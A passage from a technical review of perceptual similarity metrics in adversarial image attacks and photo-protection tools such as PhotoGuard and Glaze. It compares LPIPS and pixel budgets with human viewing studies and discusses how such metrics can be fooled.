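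Those three attacks were externally bounded because they measured distance with AlexNet but targeted a different network, a ResNet-50. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran self-bounded attacks, which measured distance with the ResNet-50's own activations. They halved the limit to 0.25 for these attacks because AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large as ResNet-50 distances. The strongest self-bounded attack left the classifier with 39.6% accuracy.

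A self-bounded attack should be weaker, since it must leave the responses that determine the label almost unchanged. However, normalisation means that scaling up every response in one region adds nothing to the distance at the final layer. This still gives the region more influence on the result, because ResNet-50 averages its final responses over all positions before choosing a label. The classifier had also already trained on perturbations with an LPIPS limit, which may explain part of the difference between 39.6% and 2.4%.

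Self-bounded limits also make it hard to compare classifiers. Each classifier measures distance differently, so a limit of 0.25 may permit large changes for one and tiny changes for another. A classifier that reacts sharply to slight changes would produce large distances, and could look robust only because its limit permits so little. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure distance with AlexNet in their main evaluations.

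### Training classifiers on LPIPS-limited attacks

Adversarial training attacks the training images during training and teaches the classifier to label the altered versions correctly. In 2020, Laidlaw and colleagues introduced perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which uses a faster version of LPA that raises λ from 1 to 10 within one run and skips the final projection.

They tested it on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with five attacks that PAT had not trained on. These were an L-infinity attack, an L2 attack, one that moved pixels slightly, one that changed colours, and one that altered the values that JPEG compression stores. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "all five" counts an image only if the classifier withstands every attack on it.

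| Training | Unaltered images | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 22.8 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 51.3 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, bounded by AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 39.0 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

L-infinity training protects well against L-infinity attacks but hardly at all against small movements of pixels. PAT protects more evenly against the five attacks, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and LPA still defeats it almost every time.

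Pixel norms remained the standard test after PAT's result was published several years ago. In 2022, Tran and colleagues took three leading defences for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, from the public leaderboard RobustBench. All three were designed against L-infinity attacks.

### How protection tools set their limits

PhotoGuard's simpler version solves

minimise ‖Enc(x + δ) − z‖² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

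where Enc is the editing model's image encoder and z is the encoder's output for a grey image. The version that targets the model's final picture has the same limit. Its gradient is only approximate, because computing it through the whole diffusion process needs more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card has, so Salman and colleagues use just a few of the denoising steps.

The PhotoGuard paper explains that 16/255 was chosen to be large enough to disrupt the edit and small enough to escape the human eye. It is doubtful that a perturbation this large escapes notice. The budget guarantees a PSNR of only 24.0 dB, and in the viewing study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people noticed 39% of L-infinity perturbations at half that budget. Those perturbations came from attacks on classifiers, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to PhotoGuard, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls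 16/255 invisible.

*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) protects artists against people who copy their style by fine-tuning an image generator (training it further) on their work. It first makes a copy of the artwork in a different style, such as Van Gogh's, then perturbs the original so that an image encoder gives it an output similar to the copy's. Because the two pictures have the same subject and layout, most of the budget goes into changing the apparent style. Face-recognition cloaks such as Fawkes and LowKey, which don't focus on style, worked poorly against style copying even with highly visible changes.

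The Glaze objective is

minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(0, LPIPS − p) over δ

where Φ is the encoder, Ω(x, T) is the copy in target style T, α is the price of excess distance, and p is the budget, set at 0.05. This is an externally bounded design, because the LPIPS network is separate from the encoder under attack. Shan and colleagues chose LPIPS because it had become popular as a measure of the distortion that users perceive.

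The budget p came from a survey that asked 1,156 artists whether they would post perturbed versions of artworks on their own websites. At p = 0.03, 94.3% were willing, and at 0.05 more than 92% were. At 0.2, where the perturbation is clearly visible, about a third were still willing. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.2 improved artists' ratings of the protection by less than three points, so a larger budget would have put off many users for little gain.

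A budget based on what artists are willing to accept can allow visible changes. More than 80% of the artists already used watermarks or reduced the resolution of their posted images, and some said they would sacrifice image quality for protection. People who want to share family photographs may accept less distortion. The 0.05 figure also comes from the 2023 version of *Glaze*. According to the University of Chicago's *Glaze* website, the current version is 2.2, and version 2.1 included changes to resist a new attack.

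*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses altered images for data poisoning, which corrupts what a text-to-image model learns from its training set. Traditional poisoning typically needs close to 20% of the training data, which seems out of reach when a model learns from billions of images. *Nightshade* targets individual prompts instead, and reports that leading models are highly vulnerable. A limit on the change to each image is a weaker measure of such an attack's strength, because the effect also depends on how many altered images end up in the training data.

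Some newer tools still use a hard L-infinity limit instead of LPIPS. In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) compute a single perturbation within such a limit that anyone can add to any photograph. It leads the editor to treat, say, a dog as the footballer Ronaldo. L-infinity suits this design because the largest change in the pattern is the same for every photograph and needs checking only once, whereas the LPIPS distance would vary between photographs.

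### Hard limits and penalties

A hard limit ensures that every finished image meets the budget, whereas a penalty only increases the loss when an image exceeds it. Suppose a Glaze-style optimiser has a budget of 0.05 and a penalty weight α of 100. An image with an LPIPS of 0.07 adds 2 to the loss, but its total loss is still lower than that of an image within the budget if its encoder distance is more than 2 lower. Raising the weight eventually makes exceeding the budget increase the total loss, which is why LPA increases its weight λ in stages. Without a final projection, though, one can only confirm that an image meets its budget by measuring it.

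PAT shows how large the discrepancy can be. On CIFAR-10, self-bounded PAT with a limit of 0.5 and no projection reached 21.9% accuracy against a combined set of attacks. When Laidlaw and colleagues added the projection, accuracy fell to 5.8%, close to the 4.9% they got with a limit of 0.4 and no projection. They conclude that the unprojected training perturbations effectively exceeded the stated budget. This is harmless in training, where the final test uses separate attacks, but it would make a comparison of two protection tools at nominally the same LPIPS misleading.

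*Demiguise Attack* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) drops the threshold and minimises λ · LPIPS plus a term that falls to zero once the classifier errs. This loss penalises any distance, so it favours a smaller perturbation on images that are easy to attack. A method with a threshold doesn't penalise distance within the budget and may use all of it even where half would be enough. However, without a threshold the final distance varies from image to image, and no limit holds for all of them.

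### Image-wide averages and local limits

LPIPS averages over positions, so, like an average SSIM, it can hide visible damage to a face. An LPIPS of 0.05 can come from a faint change across the whole picture or, roughly, from a local distance of 0.5 in one tenth of it and none elsewhere. An L-infinity limit rules out extreme changes to any pixel, but it can still allow visible mottling on a cheek.

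An optimiser can also exploit the way a metric averages. When Wang and colleagues replaced LPIPS with SSIM in their attack, much of the noise gathered along the four edges of the image, probably because pixels near an edge fall inside fewer of SSIM's windows. Without padding, a corner pixel belongs to one window and a pixel in the middle to 121, so noise at the border lowers the average score far less.

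### What an LPIPS limit lets in

The main argument for an LPIPS limit is that it permits changes people tolerate but pixel limits forbid, such as slight shifts of sharp edges. Laidlaw and colleagues found that pixel distances varied widely across their five kinds of attack, while LPIPS distances were similar for attacks that were about equally visible. LPA also succeeded on nearly all the images that were vulnerable to L2 or spatial attacks, and on others that resisted both. A single LPIPS limit can therefore replace several narrower ones. Wang and colleagues report that their perturbations, though large in pixel terms, can resemble natural changes in lighting and contrast.

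The argument against setting an LPIPS budget is that an optimiser with access to the metric's gradients can find its errors. At the same AlexNet-based limit of 0.5, viewers noticed 9% of the PPGD perturbations and 27% of the LPA ones. That difference may exist only because PPGD left some of its budget unused. Even so, an owner evidently can't predict from a limit of 0.5 how visible the result will be, because that also depends on the optimiser.

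Pixel limits are imperfect too, but they guarantee that no pixel value changes by more than ε. LPIPS gives no such guarantee. Adding an L-infinity cap to an LPIPS limit would provide one, but a tight cap would also rule out the shifted edges and strong colour changes that are the main reason for using LPIPS.

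## Testing whether people notice the change or see something else

A budget only limits the value of a formula, so researchers have to show a perturbation to people to find out whether it is visible. They have often skipped this step. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* surveys 32 papers on attacks, of which 27, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms. A fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and half used them because other papers had. Two papers from 2026 still use pixel limits. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) constrains its attack with an Lp norm, and *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

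The questions to ask viewers depend on who will see the image. The owner of a portrait can compare the protected copy with the original, so owners should be asked whether the two look different. Most other people see only the copy, and the questions for them are whether it looks edited and what it shows, which can then be checked against the original.

### The smallest change people notice

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* measured just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes people can see. Participants started from an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step. They stopped when they first saw a difference, and they could step back to the original to check. The researchers recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. In each check, a photograph suddenly became very noisy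 at step 20, and participants had to stop within two steps of that point.

Each photograph had ten perturbations. Eight were simple patterns that differed in colour and position and changed between one and all 268,203 of the image's values. They changed every affected value by the same amount. The other two came from attacks on the classifier Inception V3, one using the single-step fast gradient sign method and the other using PGD.

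Researchers can use this design to test a distance measure without knowing where the threshold of visibility lies. If the measure matched human perception, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would score as equally far from the original, whichever pattern produced them.

The cat photograph gives the clearest evidence against pixel norms. Two of the patterns changed 288 red values each. The median participant noticed the change at a strength of 37 steps out of 255 when those values lay around the cat's eyes, and at 62 when they were scattered over the picture. At any given strength, the two patterns have the same distance under every pixel norm, including L0, L2 and L-infinity, so no pixel norm can explain why people noticed one at a much lower strength.

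Changing more of the picture can make a perturbation harder to see. In the panda image, participants noticed a change to a central square of 101 by 101 pixels at a median strength of 6, but noticed a change to the whole image only at 9.5. The researchers suspect that the edge of the square, which a pixel norm cannot account for, stood out against the black-and-white animal.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, use the same 42 people's answers to show that the common L-infinity budget of 8 is too low for some perturbations and too high for others. When the perturbation was confined to a small block in the middle of the cat photograph, participants typically noticed nothing until its strength reached 35, but Inception V3 labelled the cat a lynx from a strength of 20. A test limited to 8 would miss these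 attacks. On the panda, people already noticed the single-step attack at 4, so a budget of 8 allows plainly visible perturbations. Raising the budget to cover the attacks on the cat would allow even more visible ones on the panda.

Sen and colleagues also calculated how poorly each measure matches human perception. For each photograph, they divided the largest distance at which a change became just noticeable by the smallest. A perfect measure would give a ratio of 1. The table shows their estimates, which use median thresholds and exclude trials in which people never noticed anything. L3 is a pixel norm like L2, but it cubes the changes instead of squaring them.

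| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity | 14.0 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Inception V3 responses, L2 | 512 | 683 | 381 |

The huge ratio for SSIM should be treated with some caution because two of the ten patterns changed a single red value, which hardly moves an average over the whole image. In about half of the trials with those patterns, people gave up without seeing any difference. Few real attacks look like that, but the mismatch also appears between perturbations that cover the picture. On the macaw, the median just-noticeable L2 distance was 1,049 for the PGD attack and 4,402 for a change to every value, which is more than four times as large. In a separate comparison of how much each measure varied, L3 varied least, though it still varied a lot.

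The result for network distances is weaker evidence about LPIPS than it seems, because the researchers compared only the last hidden layer of Inception V3, whereas LPIPS combines several layers. They also used the same network that two of their perturbations had attacked. On the macaw image, the median distance at which people noticed the change was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for the PGD attack. An attack on a classifier tends to push the responses of its late layers far from their original values, so a distance computed from those responses will overstate how different the picture looks. An attacker trying to get a visible change past the metric would want the distance to understate the difference.

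### How visibility and LPIPS rise together

Laidlaw and colleagues used a quicker test with many more images. Participants on a crowdsourcing platform saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, which covered seven attacks at three strengths each. The table shows how often people answered "different", with each attack's limit in brackets. L-infinity and L2 limits are on the 0 to 255 scale.

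| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 7% (2) | 11% (4) | 39% (8) |
| L2 | 8% (600) | 12% (1,200) | 51% (2,400) |
| Changes to JPEG values | 6% (0.0625) | 16% (0.125) | 51% (0.25) |
| Small movements of pixels | 8% (0.025) | 17% (0.05) | 37% (0.1) |
| Recolouring | 14% (0.03) | 42% (0.06) | 75% (0.12) |
| PPGD, limited by LPIPS | 7% (0.25) | 9% (0.5) | 25% (1) |
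| LPA, limited by LPIPS | 14% (0.25) | 27% (0.5) | 45% (1) |

People also answered "different" for 4.1% of pairs in which the two images were identical. If they also guessed "different" for 4.1% of the changes they failed to see, they really noticed (0.39 − 0.041) / (1 − 0.041), or about 36%, of the changes at an L-infinity limit of 8, rather than 39%. These false alarms matter most for weak perturbations. At a limit of 2, the same correction reduces the share from 7% to about 3%.

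A perturbation can also look less visible because the viewing task is hard. At an L-infinity distance of 4, only 11% of these answers were "different", whereas the typical participant in the other experiment noticed the single-step attack on the panda at that distance. The experiments used different photographs and attacks, so the task may not explain the whole gap. Still, someone who can flip between two versions for as long as they like, as an owner can when checking a protected portrait against the original, will surely notice more than someone who sees each for one second.

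The table also suggests that people can often notice a perturbation even when its PSNR is respectable. They noticed about half of the perturbations at an L2 limit of 2,400, which, spread over a 224 by 224 colour image, is a typical change of about 6 steps per value and a PSNR of about 32 dB.

For each attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues compared how often people noticed the change with the average LPIPS distance. The correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet and slightly lower with ResNet-50, and even an untrained network matched human answers better than L2 did. Their version of LPIPS leaves out the weights normally learned for the network's features, so those weights cannot explain the agreement.

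### Why both results can be true

One experiment tested whether a single distance marks the point at which people notice a change in a given photograph, and found that none of the measures it tested fits human perception. The other found a correlation of 0.94 between an attack's average LPIPS and its average visibility. These results are compatible because a measure can be good at ranking attacks and still have no fixed threshold for individual images.

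Averaging hides the kind of variation seen with the cat's eyes. Suppose an attack puts noise on 100 portraits, all with an LPIPS of 0.3, and the noise falls on hair in half of them and on smooth skin in the other half. If people notice 10% of the first group and 70% of the second, the attack's average visibility is 40%, which may fall on a line with other attacks. For the owner of a portrait in the second group, 40% is far too low. The crowd study could hardly have measured such differences, because it collected only about five answers per pair, and a percentage based on five answers can easily be off by 20 points.

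The two experiments also tested different image changes and measures. The first did not test LPIPS, and the second included no attack confined to an animal's eyes or to a single pixel. Neither experiment's results contradict what the other found for the changes and measures it tested.

Two of the seven attacks in the crowd study, PPGD and LPA, could have exploited the metric under test, because they optimised images directly under a limit on the same AlexNet distance. The high correlation of 0.94 includes both attacks, which is some evidence that LPIPS can still match human judgement when images are optimised against it. But both attacks were trying to fool a classifier, and neither searched for the most visible change that LPIPS would allow. The correlation therefore can't be assumed to apply to perturbations designed to look bad and score well.

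Comparing average LPIPS gives a reasonable first guess at which protection tool will make less visible changes. Judging the changes to a particular image invisible also requires at least checking the areas people look at first, such as the eyes.

### Whether an altered image passes as real

Unrestricted attacks don't limit how much the pixels can change. They may recolour a wall or redraw a background, and they aim for a picture that looks natural rather than one that matches its original. *Scooter* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard procedure for testing whether such images look real to people, with software for running the study. Participants rate one image at a time from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real", without comparing it with the original. Most people who see a protected portrait online don't have the original to compare it with either.

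Much of the procedure screens out unreliable answers. Before the main task, participants must read five colour-vision plates correctly, because many of these attacks change colours. They must then pick the edited image in at least five of six pairs. The researchers made those edits with an ordinary photo editor so participants would not learn the signs of a particular attack. In the main task, each person rates 50 unaltered photographs, 50 altered ones and six attention checks. For the first experiment, the researchers invited 128 people, and only 74 gave usable ratings.

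*Scooter* also uses an equivalence test instead of the usual test for a difference. An attack passes only if the data rule out a gap of more than 0.2 points, in either direction, between ratings of real and altered images. Finding no significant difference would not show that the attack is invisible, because with few participants even a large difference can fail to reach significance.

For example, suppose unaltered photographs score 0.05 points higher than altered ones. If the standard error is 0.05, the plausible range for the true gap is about −0.03 to 0.13, and the attack passes the equivalence test. If the standard error is 0.2, the range is about −0.28 to 0.38. The ordinary test would still find no significant difference, but the attack fails the equivalence test because the study was too imprecise to show that the images look equally real.

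Fazlija and colleagues chose the limit of 0.2 by repeatedly drawing groups of 50 participants from their data and measuring how much the average rating of unaltered photographs varied. Like the limits on SSIM and LPIPS, it applies to an average, so an attack could still just meet it if one image in twenty fell from "definitely real" to "definitely modified", as long as the ratings of the rest didn't fall.

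The study tested six attacks with 346 participants in all. The first three attacks change colours, and the last three use diffusion models. The success rate is the share of 2,966 photographs on which the attack fooled the classifier.

| Attack | Success | Unaltered images | Altered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
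| Natural Color Fool | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

No attack came close to passing. Even AdvPP, the most convincing, had a gap more than five times the permitted size. People also rated unaltered photographs lower when they saw them alongside images from AdvPP or ACA, presumably because they became less sure what a real photograph looked like. A study that reported only the ratings of altered images would not show this drop.

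The researchers tested the attacks on a classifier already trained on norm-limited adversarial examples. Fooling it may have required larger changes than in the original papers, which the researchers offer as one explanation for why their images look worse than the samples in those papers. The results therefore don't prove that the same attacks would be as obvious against an ordinary classifier. The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 29, and an unusually large share were South African.

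*Scooter* also compares human ratings with automated measures of realism, and the two disagree strongly. Natural Color Fool, which people found the least convincing, did best on the combined automated score, while ACA and AdvPP did worst. Ranking the six attacks by the gap in human ratings and by the combined score gives a rank correlation of about −0.94. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that researchers can't rely on these metrics alone.

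That conclusion is sensible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Its metrics compare the whole collection of altered images with the whole collection of originals, whereas LPIPS compares each altered image with its own original. Natural Color Fool supplied about 2,700 successful images and AdvPP only about 240. The Fréchet distance, one of the measures in the score, tends to come out too high for small collections, and here the two smallest collections have the two largest distances. Some of the reversed ranking may therefore reflect how often each attack succeeded rather than how its images look. A fairer test would use the same number of images for every attack, made from the same photographs.

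A vision-language model was not a safe substitute for human viewers either. GPT-4o, which rated every image on the same scale, recognised between 89% and 95% of the altered images from four of the attacks as modified, but only 61% for ACA and 29% for AdvPP. It detected crude changes but failed on the attack that people also struggled with most. Newer models may do better, but researchers would first have to check them against human ratings. Rating a full set of images costs roughly $5 with a model and about £215 with a human study, so a model can still be useful for weeding out obvious failures before paying people to rate the rest.

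### Comparing the score with harmless changes

Both kinds of viewing study need unaltered images as controls. Identical pairs let a reader tell how many of the "different" answers were guesses. Ratings need unaltered photographs for comparison, because an average of 0.6 might otherwise look like a sign of tampering, even though some untouched pictures score no higher.

Similarity metrics need the same kind of baseline. An LPIPS of 0.07 is hard to interpret without knowing how much everyday handling changes the score. To find out, the owner can make two copies of the original photograph, one saved again as a high-quality JPEG and the other trimmed by a pixel or two at the edges and stretched back to size. The owner then scores both against the original, using the same code and settings as for the protected image. Few people would object to either change, so these scores show how much distance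 the metric assigns to differences that don't matter.

The comparison works only between changes of a similar kind. Small shifts inflate pixel distances, so a trimmed copy can measure much farther from the original than a protective perturbation that is visible as grain. A smaller distance than the trimmed copy's is therefore weak evidence that a perturbation is invisible. JPEG copies are a better comparison for faint noise. Random noise of the same strength as the perturbation is better still, because it shows whether the optimised pattern scores unusually well for its size.

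A viewing study can also include the harmless copies. If people call 6% of re-saved photographs "different" and 7% of protected ones, the protection is barely more noticeable than ordinary re-saving. If they call 30% of the protected ones different, a low LPIPS score no longer supports the claim that the protection is hard to see. People should see the file as the owner will share it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues store each perturbed image with ordinary 8-bit values before checking that their attack still works. The same precaution makes sense when testing visibility, since rounding can change a faint pattern.

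### When the change alters what the picture shows

A viewer may also notice nothing odd and yet see a different thing. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* describes a 2018 experiment by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter that used handwritten digits and very small photographs. In its account, people could assign two altered images to different categories even when both were equally far from the original in L0, L2 or L-infinity distance. The later study objects that people notice changes in a normal-sized photograph well before they take it for something else. That is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of visibility, but it also means that the experiment tested whether people see something else, which the other studies did not.

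Invariance adversarial examples exploit a classifier's failure to react to changes that it should react to, whereas ordinary adversarial examples exploit its excessive sensitivity. The standard example is a handwritten 3 altered into an 8 that the classifier still labels a 3. Jacobsen and colleagues drew attention to this kind of failure in 2019, and Tramèr and colleagues worked out the consequences in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* in 2020.

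Suppose x is a 3, x′ is an 8, and the distance between them is at most the budget ε. A classifier f can't be right about both images and also robust around x. If it is right about x, then f(x) = 3. If it is also robust, its answer is by definition the same everywhere within ε of x, so f(x′) = 3, which is wrong because x′ is an 8.

A classifier can be robust to small perturbations and still miss a change that people notice. For example, a digit classifier might first round every pixel value below 0.5 down to 0 (black) and every other value up to 1 (white). On clean images of white digits on a black background, no perturbation with an L-infinity distance below 0.5 can alter the rounded image, so the classifier is perfectly robust at a budget of 0.4. If grey strokes with the value 0.4 are added to close the gaps in a 3, a person sees an 8 with two faint strokes. The rounding removes those strokes,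 so the classifier still outputs "3", as its robustness guarantees.

Tramèr and colleagues produced such images of handwritten digits and had people label them. People gave some images within the budget a new label, while classifiers with a mathematical guarantee of robustness kept the old one. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made classifiers less accurate on these images. The data partly explains this. If rounded strokes are enough to identify nearly every digit in the test set, a classifier can ignore the grey ones without losing accuracy there, and both its ordinary accuracy and robustness figures look excellent.

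This probably doesn't carry over very far to photographs at the usual pixel budgets. The grey strokes have a contrast of 0.4, or 102 steps out of 255, while changes to photographs are typically limited to 8 or 16 steps. A faint shape can be visible at that strength, as the square on the panda was at 6, but people would still recognise a panda with a slightly lighter square on it. Making the panda look like another animal requires much larger changes to the fur, face and outline.

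The risk is greater when the label depends on a small or faint detail, such as a pale shadow on a scan or the colour of a distant traffic light. A change that nobody would mind in a holiday photograph could then alter the correct answer. L0 budgets need the same caution even in ordinary pictures, because they limit how many values change but not by how much. The 288 values in the cat experiment cover only 96 pixels, at three colour values each, but that is enough to repaint a small eye completely.

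A small pixel budget gives some protection against changing what an image shows, but unrestricted attacks and generous perceptual limits remove it. Fazlija and colleagues note that ACA produces entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, usually with the main object drawn in an abstract way. Their participants judged whether these images looked modified but were not asked what they showed. If an image labelled as one species of lizard no longer shows that species, a classifier that gives a different name has not made a mistake. Counting that image as a success overstates how well the attack works, however natural the image looks.

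Testing whether people see something else requires a separate question from whether they notice the change. For an attack on a classifier, people who have not seen the original should label the altered image, and the attack succeeds only if their label matches the original's while the classifier's label changes. For a protected portrait, viewers should see only the protected copy and try to find the same person among photographs of several people who look alike. Showing them the original first would spoil the test by revealing who they were supposed to see.

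## Attacks on similarity measures and ways to harden them

An attacker can also target the similarity measure itself, either by raising the distance between two images that look the same or by lowering it between two that look different. These two kinds of attack defeat different uses of the measure.

Only an attack that lowers the measured distance can get a visibly mottled portrait past a closeness limit. An attack that raises the distance makes a clean portrait fail, which wastes the owner's time but doesn't let a bad portrait through.

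Attacks that raise the measured distance do more harm in copy detection. A platform that looks for banned or copyrighted pictures compares each upload with its stored copies, and it misses a copy that scores as a different picture. These attacks can also inflate an effect score that increases with the distance between two edited outputs. If a faint trace of the perturbation survives in the output and raises the measured distance, the protection may look strong even though the edit succeeded.

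Most published attacks raise the measured distance, so the usual evidence that a metric "is not robust" applies only indirectly to limits on how far a perturbed image may be from the original.

### Raising the distance between images that look the same

Ghildyal and Liu tested many metrics on the 12,227 BAPPS triplets for which all voters chose the same distorted version. For each metric, they took the version it scored as closer to the reference and perturbed it until the other version scored closer.

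They used three attacks. The single-step attack changes each value by up to 6.4 steps out of 255, and PGD by up to 3.8. The third changes one pixel, which it finds by trial and error using only the metric's outputs. The table shows how often each attack reversed the ranking, counting only triplets on which the metric originally agreed with people. WaDIQaM-FR is another quality measure based on a neural network.

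| Measure | Triplets | Single step | PGD | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 9,750 | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 9,883 | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 10,191 | 87% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 11,303 | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 10,976 | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 11,158 | 27% | 21% | 67% |

The successful PGD perturbations against the AlexNet version of LPIPS had an average root mean square change of 1.3 steps. Ghildyal and Liu judged visibility themselves, without a viewing study. In the viewing study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people seldom noticed L-infinity perturbations of about this size, so probably far fewer than 78% of these changes are visible, though some may be.

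A small error can be enough to reverse a metric's ranking. A perturbation δ cannot change an image's L2 distance from the reference by more than the length of δ, so L2 rankings flip only when the two versions were nearly tied. Near ties matter for LPIPS too. PGD flipped 99% of the triplets on which AlexNet LPIPS already disagreed with people. The average gap between the two LPIPS distances was 0.024 on those triplets, compared with 0.169 on the others.

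The flip rates also depend on the images. On 768 by 768 photographs from CLIC, a collection for testing image compression, PGD flipped 99.7% of the AlexNet LPIPS rankings and 32.5% of the DISTS rankings. On 256 by 256 images from the PieAPP collection, where more than 85% of people preferred the same version, it flipped 73.3% of the LPIPS rankings and 3.7% of the DISTS rankings. PGD flipped a smaller share of rankings for DISTS than for LPIPS in all three collections, but changing a single pixel was enough to flip two thirds of the DISTS rankings on BAPPS.

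An attacker who wants a large distance can maximise it directly. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, searched for the perturbation that moves a network's responses farthest from those to the original:

maximise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.05

Here φ stands for the responses that LPIPS compares. Nearly all of the perturbed photographs from ImageNet-100 had an LPIPS distance above 0.5, which the researchers treat as the point where people notice a change. Some of these high distances may reflect changes that people can see, although the researchers call the perturbations nearly imperceptible. A limit of 0.05 allows changes of almost 13 steps out of 255, and people already noticed many L-infinity perturbations at a limit of 8 steps.

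DreamSim fails at much smaller perturbations. In *LipSim* (2023), the same research group, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, attacked it on NIGHTS, the image triplets Fu and colleagues had trained it on. They perturbed only the reference image, which changes both distances in a triplet. DreamSim's agreement with people fell from 96.2% to 46.3% at an L2 budget of 0.5, to 16.7% at 1.0 and to 0.9% at 2.0. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an L2 distance of 2.0 is a typical change of 1.3 steps. Guessing would give 50% agreement, so at that budget the attacker effectively controls which image DreamSim rates as closer to the reference.

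In a separate test on 500 ImageNet photographs, perturbations with an L2 budget of 1.0 produced an average DreamSim distance of about 0.6 between a photograph and its perturbed copy. In the researchers' examples, pairs of ordinary images at such distances have plainly different content. Someone using DreamSim to measure how much of a picture survives an edit could therefore get a large distance from an invisible change.

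#### Whether a second metric helps

A perturbation made to flip one metric's ranking may also flip another's. Ghildyal and Liu attacked AlexNet LPIPS by moving pixels slightly, kept the 2,726 successful images that still looked unchanged to them, and scored them with other metrics. Moving pixels alone flipped 4% of the correct rankings by SSIM and 6% of those by DISTS and VGG LPIPS. After 20 further steps of PGD against AlexNet LPIPS, the rates rose to 26% for SSIM, 33% for DISTS and 43% for VGG LPIPS. On the clearer PieAPP triplets, PGD perturbations that had flipped AlexNet LPIPS rankings flipped only 3.7% for SSIM, 4.0% for DISTS and 11.4% for VGG LPIPS.

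A second metric can therefore detect many perturbations made against the first, but LPIPS with a different network is a poor choice. VGG LPIPS had the highest flip rate of all the metrics in both of these PGD tests.

### Lowering the distance between images that look different

There is little direct evidence for this kind of attack. Ghildyal and Liu include one experiment, in which they used PGD to perturb the version that was farther from the reference according to both people and AlexNet LPIPS. This made it score closer than the other version in 6,758 of 11,303 triplets (59.9%), with an average change again of about 1.3 steps.

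So an optimiser can lower an LPIPS score almost as easily as raise it, but the experiment does not show how far the score can fall. The perturbed version only had to score closer to the original than another distorted image did. Getting a visibly damaged portrait below a fixed limit of 0.05 may be much harder. Ghildyal and Liu also ran this reversed attack on only one metric.

#### Metamers

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied model metamers, which are images that an optimiser adjusts until they produce the same responses as a natural image at one layer of a network. If the network ignored only the differences that people ignore, people would recognise its metamers.

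*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises a study in which Feather and colleagues tested more than a dozen vision networks and asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers remained somewhat recognisable, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people sorted them little better than chance. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) also finds that recognition drops sharply for late layers of standard networks, but it used other networks instead of people to identify the images.

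A metric that compares only one deep layer fails completely on a metamer, because the distance is close to zero although the two images look nothing alike. DreamSim is exposed to this problem because it compares only final embeddings. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem with CLIP, one of the types of model inside DreamSim. They adjusted a grey image until its embedding matched that of a photograph, and the result looked like noise.

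LPIPS should be harder to fool in this way because it also compares early layers, and DISTS compares the pixels as well. But a closeness limit needs a much higher standard than recognisability, because a portrait with a mottled cheek is still easy to recognise.

Matching several networks at once leaves an optimiser less freedom. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) switches between networks every few optimisation steps. Late-layer metamers of a single network remain unrecognisable, but those matched to several networks can look natural. This suggests that limiting the distances measured by several unrelated networks would be harder to exploit than limiting the distance measured by one, though the experiment did not test this.

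#### Moving one real picture towards another

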